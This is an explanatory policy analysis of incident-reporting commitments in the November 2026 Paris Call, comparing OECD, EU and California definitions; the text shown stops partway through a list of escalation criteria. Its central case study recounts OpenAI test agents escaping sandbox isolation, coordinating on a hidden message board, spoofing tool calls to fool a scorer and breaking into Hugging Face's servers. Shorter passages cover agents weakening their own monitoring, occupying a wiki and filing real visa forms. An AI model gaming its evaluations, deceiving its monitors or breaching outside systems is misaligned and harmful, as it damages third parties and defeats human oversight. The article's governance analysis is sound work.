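# Incident reporting and the division of responsibilities in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (November 2026)

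## The Paris Call and what it says about reporting

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is an international declaration on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Heads of state and government and the leaders of AI companies signed it on 9 November 2026, at a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron held at the Élysée Palace in Paris and by video link. The signatories promise to cooperate on testing the most capable AI models, deciding who is responsible for what, and telling one another about serious incidents. The declaration is separate from the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which France launched in 2018.

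The declaration deals with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and with developers, the companies that train them. An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Incident reporting means that whoever learns of such an event tells somebody who can act on it, such as a regulator, another government or a competitor with the same weakness. Airlines and hospitals have done this for decades, but the practice is new in AI, and governments may not hear of an incident. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, made this point in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). He described how models from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and how versions of Anthropic's model Claude entered a company's systems without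 permission. He added that these were only the cases France knew about, and that it would be naive to assume there were no others.

### The meeting and the steps before it

The meeting took place on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, a yearly conference on international cooperation. Macron said there were about fifty participants, some in person and others by video. According to the Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026), they included the leaders of eight states besides France, the US Treasury Secretary, representatives of the United Nations and the OECD, the heads of seven AI companies, and researchers such as Yoshua Bengio.

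Macron wrote in a post the same day that everyone had made commitments on three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after a serious incident, and more responsibility for developers. Stanciuc reproduced the post in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* described the second priority as "faster" sharing, but Macron wrote *mieux* ("better"), and the declaration sets no time limit.

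The signatories name five earlier initiatives as groundwork:

- The Hiroshima process, which the G7 countries began in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, including a promise to work towards reporting incidents.
- At the Seoul AI Summit in May 2024, companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises to publish how they assess severe risks and which risks they would refuse to run.
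- At the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June 2026, leaders met AI executives over a working lunch, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for an "international forum" on guardrails, as SecurityWeek reported.
- On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council met on AI at France's request, with Altman in the room and the heads of Anthropic and Hugging Face, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, on screen.
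- The "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" of 21 September 2026 is a statement by national leaders that the most capable models must stay under human control.

The Call for Control comes closest of these five to the Paris Call on reporting. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, started it, and 22 leaders from 20 countries backed it at its launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the published text, opens with AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. The leaders asked governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control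 call* (2026). They also asked for mandatory testing before release, and asked UN members to consider a new international body that would, among other things, verify compliance.

France did not sign the Call for Control at its launch. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported the missing signature on 23 September and rightly cautioned that it was not the same as opposition. Stanciuc noted that Japan and the United Kingdom had not signed either. Seven weeks later, all three governments signed the Paris Call, which cites the Call for Control as useful groundwork. The citation does not bind them to the contents of the Call for Control, and the Paris Call's wording on incident reports is weaker.

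France's role in this is fairly new. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote that the French government had signed international declarations on the grave threats from AI while playing those threats down, and had almost caused the EU's AI Act to fail by trying to soften its rules for powerful systems. By Barrot's account, the incidents of summer 2026 led France to take the matter to the Security Council.

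### Who signed

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) both give the text of the declaration and a list of signatories, but the lists differ.

| | Canada, 9 November | Netherlands, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
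| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None |

According to a note on the Canadian page, the statement "remains open to new endorsements and is being updated", which explains most of this. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom probably endorsed it this way, although the Dutch ministry gives 9 November as the signing date for all nine states on its list. Those nine are France and the eight others whose leaders the Élysée counted at the meeting, so the three additional governments had at least taken part in the talks.

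The British case is the least clear. The Prime Minister's Office reported in *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) that Andy Burnham joined the call, offered the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute and spoke of putting AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The note did not mention a signature, but the office released it more than two hours before the Élysée posted the declaration, so the omission is weak evidence either way.

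Late endorsements cannot explain why the Dutch list omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company that the Élysée had listed as a participant and Canada as a signatory. The company may have withdrawn, or the Dutch ministry may have worked from a different list; neither government gave a reason. The Dutch ministry also left out the whole civil-society group: Bengio's research organisation LawZero, the risk-management group SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, and the French foreign-policy institute Ifri. Stanciuc, writing on the evening of 10 November, still counted six states and ten companies, the same as the Canadian figures. The Dutch list is therefore the most complete for states.

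The clauses addressed to "developers of frontier models" apply to only some of the companies that signed. Anthropic and OpenAI train frontier models, and Mistral AI is the leading French developer. Hugging Face mainly hosts models made by others, Synthesia sells AI-generated video, and Black Forest Labs sells image generators.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. Stanciuc reported that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. For reporting, these absences matter more than the number of signatories. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are American companies, so the government best placed to receive their reports has made no promise about what it will do with them or whom it will tell. Google, one of the largest developers, is outside any exchange the signatory companies set up among themselves. The European Commission is on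 neither Paris list, although its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had signed the Call for Control in September and its AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act.

### The published versions

Even the title varies between versions. The English version from the host, the Élysée, is titled *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Dutch ministry called it a "Paris Declaration". The Élysée's French version, *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), uses the single word *sécurité* for "safety and security", though its opening sentence distinguishes the two ideas as *sûre* and *sécurisée*.

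One difference between the versions is substantive. A passage before the commitments sets out what the participants agreed was urgent. In the Élysée's English text and the Dutch one, they call for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The version from the Prime Minister of Canada omits verification. The Canadian page has the earlier time stamp, by about an hour if the stamp is in Ottawa time, so Ottawa may have posted a slightly older draft, written before "verification" was added.

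Verification would let an outsider check whether a party does what it has promised. For incidents, the outsider would need enough access to discover that a company had failed to report one. The declaration does not use the word again. It does provide for independent evaluation of models, but that would not reveal an unreported incident. Incident reporting, by contrast, is on the list of urgent matters in all three English versions and has its own commitment later in the text.

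### The three commitments

In the first commitment, on evaluation, policy makers, researchers and developers agree to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. They single out misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with models that escape human control. They also agree to publish their evaluation findings, except sensitive ones, in a standard format, and to create a shared repository that the public can read.

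The next principle, responsibility and accountability, holds each actor answerable for its own role. The signatories commit to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Policy makers acknowledge that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, and developers promise, among other things, to disclose known risks and to be able to shut their models down. Reporting appears once under this principle, in the phrase "transparent reporting lines that protect internal researchers". These lines run from staff to management within a company and do not carry reports outside it.

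The last commitment covers information sharing, reporting and early warning. It is short: four sentences in three paragraphs.

### The reporting clauses, line by line

The opening sentence commits policy makers, researchers and developers to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but it doesn't specify what any of them will do. Researchers are also hard to find among the signatories. The Dutch list contains only governments and companies, and the Canadian list adds four organisations, some of which do research.

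The signatories call the deployment of rapid alert systems "essential" to stop risks from cascading and to respond together to new threats. They want these systems to build on existing incident response arrangements, including those in cybersecurity, where national response teams already exchange warnings. They do not say who should deploy, run or pay for the systems, so a government could agree with the full text and still wait for another to act first.

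Most of what the declaration says about reporting is in its third sentence, where the signatories "recognize the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements" for two purposes. The first is to align on how to classify incidents, so that different countries rate the same event as equally serious. The second is to share timely information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and on other "material precursor signals of serious harm". Including precursor signals is ambitious because it extends reporting to signs that come before any damage. The signatories define neither precursor signals nor AI control incidents.

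The same sentence contains three routes for sharing information. The route between companies and government is familiar from regulated industries. Because the wording is "between", it also covers a government warning a company, for example after its intelligence service has noticed an attack on a model. The route between governments matters because a model trained in one country can do damage in another. Direct exchange among AI companies would help when several developers share a weakness, because the first to find it could warn the others. None of the three routes includes the public or the people an incident has harmed, whereas the signatories agreed on a public repository for evaluation results.

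At the end of the sentence, the signatories say they see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" and what its scope might be.

In the final sentence, policy makers commit to offering secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers, people who raise concerns about wrongdoing or danger, often from inside an organisation. These channels add a source of information that does not depend on a company's willingness to report on itself.

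The Paris Call doesn't say who should receive reports, when they are due, which incidents are serious enough to report, or what the penalty is for not reporting. A working reporting rule needs all four. The break-in at Hugging Face illustrates the problem. OpenAI's models got past the protections that were supposed to cut them off from the internet and entered Hugging Face's platform. That is plainly a cyber incident and, on any ordinary reading, an AI control incident too. Suppose it happened again tomorrow, and OpenAI wanted to follow the Paris Call to the letter.

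OpenAI would first need to know which government to tell. It could be the United States, where OpenAI has its headquarters, or France, since Barrot describes Hugging Face as a Franco-American platform, or any other country with affected users. The signatories have not designated an authority in any of these countries, or a common contact point. The only guidance on timing is the word "timely". A report within a few hours would qualify, and a lawyer could probably defend one made after several weeks. OpenAI would also have to judge whether the event was grave enough to report, because the declaration uses the words "serious" and "material" without specifying a number of victims, a sum of money or what a model must have done. If the company kept quiet, it would face no consequences under the declaration, because the signatories set no penalty and gave nobody the task of finding unreported incidents.

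The omissions are defensible. Nine governments and nine or ten companies were unlikely to agree on deadlines and thresholds in a text of about two pages, and they wrote of strengthening "existing" arrangements, some of which already contain such details. If the declaration leads regulators to bring those rules closer together, it will have achieved something that new deadlines might have made harder. But on this reading, the content of any duty comes entirely from outside the declaration, and a signatory country with no reporting arrangement has nothing to strengthen.

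### Commit, recognize, explore

Diplomats choose verbs carefully, and the verbs in the Paris Call differ widely in strength. To "commit" to something is to promise to do it. Policy makers commit to offer channels for whistleblowers, so in a year anyone can check whether the Dutch or Canadian government has one, and a government that doesn't will have broken its promise.

To "recognize the value of" stronger reporting is only to hold an opinion about it, so a government meets that clause in full by signing. If it then changes nothing, nobody can show a breach. The wording on a cooperation mechanism is weaker still, since honestly "exploring whether" can end in the answer no. The exploring also falls under "recognize the value of", so the signatories have agreed that it would be worthwhile but have not promised to do it.

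The firmness of the language varies with the subject. Signatories "agree to publish" the results of model evaluations, and developers "commit to implement" shutdown mechanisms. On incidents, the general heading uses the word "committed", but the sentence beneath it uses only "recognize". Macron's summary, in which everyone had made commitments on sharing alerts, fits the heading much better than that sentence. A plausible reason for the weaker wording is that companies can implement shutdown mechanisms on their own, while exchanging incident reports means giving sensitive information to competitors and foreign governments on terms that nobody has yet negotiated. The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks teeth, and the wording on reporting supports that complaint.

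Even the strongest of these verbs creates no legal duty. The Call is a political promise, and the consequence of breaking it is embarrassment. A treaty is an agreement between states under international law and normally uses "shall" for what the parties must do. That word does not appear in the full text of the Call from the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and companies signed it alongside governments. The text has no clause on ratification, entry into force or the settlement of disputes, and the signatories set no date for reviewing progress.

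The Paris Call's closest link to the law is its commitment to comply with safety standards set by national authorities. If those standards include incident reporting, a company that signed has publicly promised to follow a rule that already bound it; otherwise, the promise adds nothing. A developer that signed in November and hid a serious incident in December would not violate any obligation under the Paris Call. Whether it broke the law would depend on the country and on whether a statute there counted the event as an incident.

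## What counts as an AI incident

Three terms in the declaration's reporting clause are still undefined: serious cyber incidents, AI control incidents and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". The signatories want countries to classify incidents in the same way, so their definitions will have to fit the ones regulators already use. The main existing definitions come from the OECD, the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on frontier models. They differ on whether harm must have occurred for an event to count as an incident.

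### Definitions in use

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), which has no legal force, gives the broadest definitions. It defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which harm results, directly or indirectly, from the way people develop or use AI systems or from a malfunction in them. If the harm is grave enough, the event is a serious incident. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, including a near miss, and a serious hazard is one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident.

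The AI Act has only one of these categories, the serious incident. Under Article 3(49), as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), an incident or malfunction involving an AI system is serious if it causes, even indirectly, one of four kinds of harm. The OECD's four kinds are nearly the same.

| Harm to | OECD incident | OECD serious incident | AI Act serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Injury or harm to health | Death or serious harm to health | Death or serious harm to health |
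| Critical infrastructure | Disruption of its management and operation | Serious and irreversible disruption | Serious and irreversible disruption |
| Rights | Violation of human rights, or breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights | Serious violation or breach | Infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights |
| Property and surroundings | Harm to property, communities or the environment | Serious harm to any of these | Serious harm to property or the environment |

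The Act sets no minimum severity for infringements of rights. In September 2025, the European Commission proposed in draft guidance on high-risk AI systems that only large-scale infringements be reportable, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. DLA Piper noted companies' complaints that many of the definition's terms are vague.

Near misses appear in the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code that developers can use to show that they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models, but not in the Act itself. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, found them in three of the code's measures. Under these measures, a developer has to take near misses into account when it identifies risks, reassesses its safety framework and updates its report on a model. The developer doesn't have to file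 an incident report about them.

SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident", which has four limbs:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes to pass and does harm. The law sets the scale at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.
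3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A frontier model turns "deceptive techniques" on its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that the first three limbs require actual harm. If thieves copied the complete weights of a frontier model, the developer would have nothing to report under the first limb until somebody was hurt. Only the fourth limb covers events without a victim, and it is limited to deception.

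### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent (a model working through a task on its own with software tools) had to exploit a given vulnerability in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. Arnold and Llerena wrote that OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and had confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access.

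Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest independent account.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents running on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal model, which was the main one involved. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible because the vulnerability did not allow the attack that the task called for. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other. On the evening of 8 July, one agent set up a message board in that store. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had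 used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. Judging by their recorded reasoning, they expected the automated scorer to check their transcripts and disqualify them, so hundreds of them looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the flags alone would have been enough. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it discovered that uploading a malicious dataset made the company's server share unrelated data, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own code on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part, and their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks.

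METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. This corrects the first accounts, including Arnold and Llerena's in July, which described the agents as trying to get the answers. METR also found spoofed tool calls, where the record showed one command while the agent ran another, in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the spoofing it saw was small in scale, and the agents' stated aim was always to trick the scorer, not the staff.

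Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company had logged more than 17,000 actions by the attacker but found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and informed law enforcement, but did not yet know whose model was responsible. OpenAI came forward on 21 July. According to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), OpenAI said it had learned of the problem only from Hugging Face's disclosure.

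METR's account is incomplete. OpenAI chose the dates and could redact non-public information. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. The investigation's scope excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the question of whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

### Is the break-in an incident?

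The Hugging Face breach is very probably an AI incident under the OECD's definition. The only doubt is whether an intrusion into a company's computers is "harm to property", but a company that has to rebuild its machines and bring in forensic specialists has suffered damage in the ordinary sense. *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), from the OECD's public monitor of AI news, reaches the same conclusion, though an AI system wrote the assessment and the page carries a warning that it does not represent the OECD's official position. It is less certain that the harm was serious, because Hugging Face contained the attack within days. Even if there was no harm, the event would still be a hazard, because agents inside a platform that distributes other people's models could plausibly have caused a great deal of harm.

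The AI Act is much harder to apply. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether it covers such events at all. One dispute is over Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The think tank cep argued in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the exemption applies here because the incident arose from an internal evaluation of an unreleased model. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, since Arnold and Llerena described only the other model as unreleased. Article 2(8) also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, and the agents did end up in the real world, though OpenAI had not meant to test them there. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use such as this testing might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would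 judge case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

If the Act does apply, the break-in must still have caused a harm that the Act covers. Nobody died, and no critical infrastructure stopped working. The break-in could have infringed the right to data protection, which is a fundamental right in EU law, but in July Hugging Face was still checking whether the agents had reached any customer data. The remaining possibility is serious harm to property. The factors in the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems include the significance of the damaged property and the permanence of the damage, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). Permanence weighs against calling the harm serious, because Hugging Face could replace what it lost.

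Commentators disagree about whether the attack was a reportable incident. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that the definition arguably would not cover it, and that the Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents only in non-binding guidance. For the first point it cites *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), which nevertheless concludes that the attack was reportable, though future incidents may not be. The AI Office's inquiry (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026) may settle some of this.

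OpenAI notified the AI Office of the break-in, but its filing is poor evidence of what the law requires, because the company is using its own judgement about what to report. It also filed a report about a dormant German-language wiki that its agents had occupied for two months, leaving about 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Hennis could not match that episode to any of the four harms. Yet OpenAI filed no formal report on a third case, the "RubyGems" security incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

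The first three categories of incident in California's SB 53 do not apply, because there was no death, injury or billion dollars of damage. Arnold and Llerena worked through the fourth element by element. One element is that the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. In July the public record did not show whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR's later finding of spoofed tool calls makes this element easier to meet, though OpenAI could answer that the agents aimed their deception at a scoring program, not at its monitoring of them. Another element is that the behaviour occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This is probably met, since ExploitGym tests hacking in a closed environment, and nobody designed it to produce falsified records or an attack on a real company.

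The last element, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest. The law's list of catastrophic risks includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so the break-in was the right kind of event. But the risk must be of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and Arnold and Llerena judged the break-in to be far from that. State officials seem to agree, since they said the event did not meet the mandatory threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Fischer and Presta found that no escape by an AI agent had clearly met that threshold by the end of November.

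The best-documented AI attack of the year counts as an incident under the OECD's definition, is a disputed case under EU law, and falls below the threshold in California law, based on largely the same facts.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring they were under. This led to no harm outside the company.

Without harm, the case is neither an OECD incident nor a serious incident under the AI Act. It could be an OECD hazard if an unwatched agent could plausibly go on to do damage, which most people who work on AI safety would accept. Under SB 53, the case is closer to the fourth limb than the break-in is in one respect, because the agents interfered with their developer's monitoring, which the limb expressly names. It would still qualify only if the agents used deception and the episode showed a greater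 risk of catastrophe. An agent that openly switches off a monitor because it has misread an instruction would not meet the deception requirement.

A regulator relying on the AI Act's definition could therefore argue that it was entitled to hear about the break-in, but not about the weakened monitoring. A report on the weakened monitoring might well be more useful for preventing the next break-in.

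### What the declaration's terms would have to mean

In the full text from the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories say they want to share information on cyber and control incidents and "other" precursor signals. Read literally, "other" implies that the incidents are themselves precursors of serious harm, so an event could qualify before anyone has been seriously hurt. That would put the declaration closer to the OECD's definition of a hazard than to the AI Act or SB 53. The drafters may not have intended this, but governments that want a broad reading can cite the wording.

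"Serious cyber incident" is the most familiar of the three terms and needs the least work. The signatories would mainly have to decide whether it covers attacks by AI systems, such as the one at Hugging Face, attacks on them, such as the theft of a model's weights, or both. Researchers often separate the two. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), for example, leaves attacks on AI systems by outsiders out of its proposals. A usable definition should cover both, because the signatories want to build on cybersecurity arrangements, and a national response team will want to hear about either kind of attack.

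Whether an event counts as an AI incident also shouldn't depend on there being a human attacker. HSF Kramer concluded that under European data-protection law, a company must assess a breach by an autonomous agent as it would any other, because the legal test is what happened to the personal data. But that law helps only when personal data are involved, and Fischer and Presta noted that most known attacks by agents exposed none.

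"AI control incident" is a newer term. It could mean any event in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set, but those limits could be either what the software blocks or what the developer intended. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI meant to isolate its agents from one another, but they set up their message board with the minimal permissions they needed to install software, in a store that nobody had designed to keep users apart. The software didn't block them from posting there, so they broke a limit only if the developer's intent counts. By that standard, they broke it on 8 July, three days before they got into Hugging Face. The developer's intent is the better standard for reporting because it captures gaps in the developer's defences, which others need to know about.

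However, the term "AI incident" covers a very wide range of intent. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the matter itself. The model acted outside its instructions, but it used a public website and did not bypass any safeguards. Nobody has defined the boundary between a control incident and an embarrassing mistake, so this case could count as either.

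The industry tried to draw this line in a draft scheme called SAFE, which Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reported in August. Members would report an event if an AI system accesses or exploits a third party's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised. They would also report certain near misses and preserve evidence such as prompts and records of the agent's actions. These criteria are concrete enough for an engineer to apply under pressure, and they clearly cover the Hugging Face incident. But the listed events mostly concern effects on outsiders, so agents that weaken their own monitoring would count only if the scheme included them among its near misses.

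A workable definition could add cases in which an AI system gets around containment, monitoring, permissions or a shutdown mechanism that its developer meant to apply, outside a test designed to see whether it would. The last condition comes from SB 53 and matters because developers deliberately provoke this behaviour in the laboratory, where it is often only a test result. The word "serious" would also need a threshold. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

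"Material precursor signal" is the vaguest term. It overlaps with "near miss" but is broader. A near miss is an event that could have done harm, such as an agent entering an outside system and leaving it intact. A signal might be only a test result, or a behaviour that models learn in training. The Hugging Face case has two good candidates. OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training from May, and that a model first gained administrator access to the shared package store on 26 June, about two weeks before the attack. Neither event hurt anyone, but in hindsight both were warnings of the July attack.

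Warning signs are easier to recognise in hindsight. Large developers see odd behaviour in training all the time, and most of it leads nowhere, so the word "material" has to separate what should be reported from the rest. Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report information if it is likely to change what governments or the public understand about the risks, for example because it is unexpected, reveals advanced capability in biology or hacking, or exposes a failure of safety or security. By that test the administrator access was material. The first message board probably was too, though engineers at another developer might have dismissed it. Companies would still have to use their judgement, but they would have a definite question to answer. No definition helps with signals that nobody notices, and OpenAI missed even the attack itself until the victim spoke up.

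### Reporting before harm occurs

Arnold and Llerena argue for early reporting mainly because a harm-based rule produces information too late to be much use. If a company has to report only when dozens of people are dead or the damage reaches a billion dollars, the authorities will already have heard. Arnold and Llerena also find SB 53's fourth category of incident circular. A developer owes a report only once it knows that a model deceived it and that the deception shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Often only an investigation could establish those things, and reports are largely meant to prompt investigations.

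*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that aviation, healthcare and industrial operations collect extensive data on near misses as well as accidents, and use them to find root causes. Near misses are usually much more common than disasters, so investigators can find a pattern before anyone dies. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because aircraft of one type fail in similar ways for years, while developers replace their models every few months. A lesson about one model may not apply to the next. But many of the lessons from July would still apply, because they concern the models' surroundings: a shared package store, exposed credentials and impossible tasks in a benchmark.

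GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Covering incidents inside companies matters as much as covering near misses, because the Hugging Face agents were in an internal test, and Arnold and Llerena expect the most capable models to be used first inside the companies that built them, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions.

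The obvious objection to making every near miss reportable is that authorities will receive too many trivial reports and may overlook the one that matters. Lawyers discussing the Commission's draft guidance speak of "reporting fatigue". The Hugging Face case shows that the problem is real. A single benchmark run produced about 1,200 breaches of isolation and 700 participants in an attack, if each agent is counted separately. Three specialists needed six days and roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits to answer seven questions about the run, an effort no regulator could repeat every week.

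The OECD's phrase "series of events" allows several related events to be counted as one incident, with one report. Not every regime is ready for this. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, criticised the Commission's draft guidance for assuming one agent, one failure and one simple cause. To reduce the reporting burden, Arnold and Llerena suggest that regulators require brief reports for a broad class of events and thorough ones for a narrow class, and let companies combine and anonymise the minor cases and submit them periodically. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) already includes the principle that the detail in documentation and reporting should be proportionate to the risk. The research centre CSET proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, which would let a government keep the mandatory part small and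 still receive other information. Regulators could then sort the reports by severity.

These replies address the amount of paperwork better than the incentives. A developer that monitors its agents closely will find more near misses than a careless one and will look worse for reporting them, so it could respond by monitoring less. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in tying reports to risk assessments without setting a minimum standard for the assessments, since a company could then avoid the duty to report by skipping the assessment. The Code of Practice partly addresses this by stating that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which Hennis thinks helped OpenAI to file a report about the wiki. GovAI would go further and pilot safe harbours, which are legal protections for companies that report early and candidly. Such protection is easier to justify for a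 near miss than for an attack with a victim, who may want compensation and has little reason to care how candid the developer was.

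## Classifying incidents by severity

Defining an incident doesn't determine how serious it is or who must be told about it. A regime that covers near misses and precursor signals will also have many more events to classify. In the text from the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories say they want to "align on incident classification" but don't say what an aligned classification would contain.

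A shared system for classifying incidents would need at least categories that every country uses in the same way, so that officials in Ottawa don't file a case as a loss of control while officials in Paris file it as a hacking attack. It would also need a severity scale that two people could apply separately and usually agree on, and escalation rules that set the criteria for passing an incident to a higher or wider authority. Without those rules, an official could know that an event was serious and still not know whether to call another government.

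Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to exchange three categories of information: exploitable flaws, threats such as unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could do large-scale harm (Future of Life Institute, 2025). These categories don't distinguish minor flaws from dangerous ones. The OECD has produced a more detailed set of categories.

### The OECD's reporting form

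Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out what a standard report should contain. They began with four existing resources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal on product recalls, its AI Incidents Monitor (which collects cases from the news), and the independent AI Incident Database. Together these had 88 criteria, meaning pieces of information about a system, product or incident, such as the country or the type of harm. Perset and colleagues kept the ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the four resources and added 19 others to fill gaps, for a total of 29.

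Only seven of the 29 items are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the country, the name of the AI system and the company behind it are all optional. The short mandatory list makes it easier for members of the public to file a report, but it also allows a valid report to omit which model was involved.

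The person reporting rates severity as hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster or "other". The form has separate fields for deaths, injuries and economic losses, but no rule for turning those figures into a severity level. A developer and a victim could therefore enter the same figures for the same event and choose different levels. The form also has no rules for escalation, because Perset and colleagues deliberately left each country free to decide how to respond.

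The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, approved the form in December 2024. Perset and colleagues encouraged national authorities to test it and planned to build it into the OECD's monitor, which would then accept reports from the public. They named no government that had promised to use it, and it is unclear whether any regulator has adopted it since. Experts from Canada, France, Japan and the Netherlands contributed to the form, but the declaration that the signatories agreed in November 2026 doesn't mention it. The form is the obvious place for the signatories to start if they want shared categories.

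### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Escalation is the subject of Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. The researchers, from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society, drew up eight criteria based on AI laws and on older rules in public health, finance and other fields. An assessor applies them in order:

1. **AI's role.** Was AI a cause of the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
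2. **Scope.** Does existing regulation exclude this field, as it often does for military uses?
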